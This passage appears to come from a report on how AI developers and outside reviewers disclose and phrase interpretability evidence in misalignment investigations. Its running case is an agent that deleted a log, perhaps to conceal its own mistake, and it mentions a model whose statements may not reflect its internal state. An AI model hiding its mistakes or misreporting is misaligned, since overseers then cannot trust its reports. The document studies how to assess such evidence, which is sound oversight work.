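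A company can, though, disclose much of what readers need to judge selection without revealing secrets, because almost everything in the table above is a date, a count or a label. Saying that it drew eight graphs and published one, for example, doesn't help a competitor or expose a customer. A company that redacts the transcript for good reasons can still publish how many harmless transcripts it compared and how it found them.

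Redaction also selects which evidence readers see. Wijk and colleagues' private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. The public version paraphrases others in curly brackets, so readers can tell which words are the agents' own. METR usually has the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted information. It would be more informative to say whether that information strengthens or weakens the findings, for example "the removed material includes two tests that weaken this conclusion".

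A right to block publication is worse, even if the company never uses it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but removed nothing and changed none of its conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but readers never see vetoed reviews, so the published ones could be a favourable sample. Companies could easily fix this by announcing every review when it starts.

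An outside reviewer's access determines what they can check in the log case. Each row of the next table adds to the one above.

| Access | What the reviewer can check | What the reviewer must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The published report | The arithmetic, and whether the claims go beyond the stated rates | That the numbers are real |
| The dated selection rule and the automatic record of analyses | Whether the analysts followed the rule and how many attempts they made | That the record is complete |
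| The transcript and permission to run the model | Whether editing the transcript changes the deletion rate | Everything about the features |
| Activations and the feature dictionary | The labels, the comparison rates and the null tests | That the company supplied representative transcripts |

The reviewer should choose what to inspect, because a company that picks the samples can leave out the awkward ones. If the automatic record lists 600 analyses and the final report misdescribes 10% of them, a reviewer who checks 30 entries at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one misdescribed analysis (1 − 0.9³⁰). Random checks can't reveal an analysis that somebody ran on another computer and never recorded.

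Even without access to the activations, a reviewer could write the code for a comparison and have the developer run it and return only the counts. The developer would still control the inputs, so the reviewer should include some transcripts for which the right answer is already known. To show that nobody altered the selection rule, the developer could publish a cryptographic hash of it before the analysis starts. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. It doesn't reveal the contents, but changing a single word of the file produces a different string.

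### Putting the strength of evidence into words

Even with full disclosure, most people will read only the summary. Forensic laboratories often word their summaries using a verbal scale, which assigns a phrase to each range of likelihood ratios. On a simple scale, with cut-offs chosen only for illustration, a ratio below 2 might be "little or no support", 2 to 10 "weak support", 10 to 100 "moderate support" and anything higher "strong support".

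Readers often misunderstand such phrases, for example by taking "strong support for concealment" to mean that concealment is probable. The phrase describes only how much the finding should raise the odds of concealment. If those odds were 1 to 1,000 beforehand, a ratio of 200 would raise them to 200 to 1,000, a probability of about 17%.

Psychologists have also described a "weak evidence effect", in which people who read that a finding weakly supports a claim become less inclined to believe the claim. They may assume that an expert with stronger evidence would have mentioned it. A reader of the log report could therefore take "weak support for concealment" as evidence against concealment. Printing the ratio beside the phrase and stating that the finding makes concealment slightly more likely should reduce the risk of this mistake.

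A phrase without a defined scale is even harder to interpret. In its September account, Anthropic wrote that interpretability evidence "weakly suggests" that Mythos 5's statements did not reflect its internal state. It used the same phrase for the claim that the research model rationalised evidence to pursue its task, and rated both findings orange on a scale from red to green. The caution is welcome, but the findings come from different measurements with different controls, and Anthropic gave no likelihood ratio for either, so readers can't tell whether it considers them equally weak.

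When investigators state how strongly a finding supports an explanation, they also have to name the alternative they compared it with. A finding can favor concealment over a routine clean-up without favoring it over a misread instruction. The phrase "consistent with concealment" includes no alternative and would be true of almost any finding.

The draft report on the deleted log might contain this sentence:

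> The agent's concealment feature activated as it deleted the log, showing that it destroyed the evidence to hide its mistake.

Using the invented figures from the earlier comparison, the analyst could write instead:

> A feature that we labelled "concealment" was active when the agent deleted the log. It was also active in 18 of 20 staged deletions that concealed something and in 24 of 40 harmless deletions, so this finding only slightly favours concealment over a harmless deletion (likelihood ratio 1.5, 95% interval 1.1 to 2.0).

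The new sentence makes clear that the analysts chose the label. It drops "showing", because a ratio of 1.5 is weak evidence, and "destroyed the evidence", because that phrase assumed the conclusion. It also leaves out the agent's mistake, because the comparison was between concealing and harmless deletions in general and did not test what this agent might have been hiding. It includes "staged" to warn readers that the 18 of 20 result may not apply to spontaneous concealment.

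That wording is more than 50 words long, which is too long for a headline. For the summary, the company could use "Our measurements of the model's internal activity do not establish why it deleted the log." If the summary kept the original sentence and the rates appeared only in an appendix, most readers would believe that the agent had covered up its mistake.
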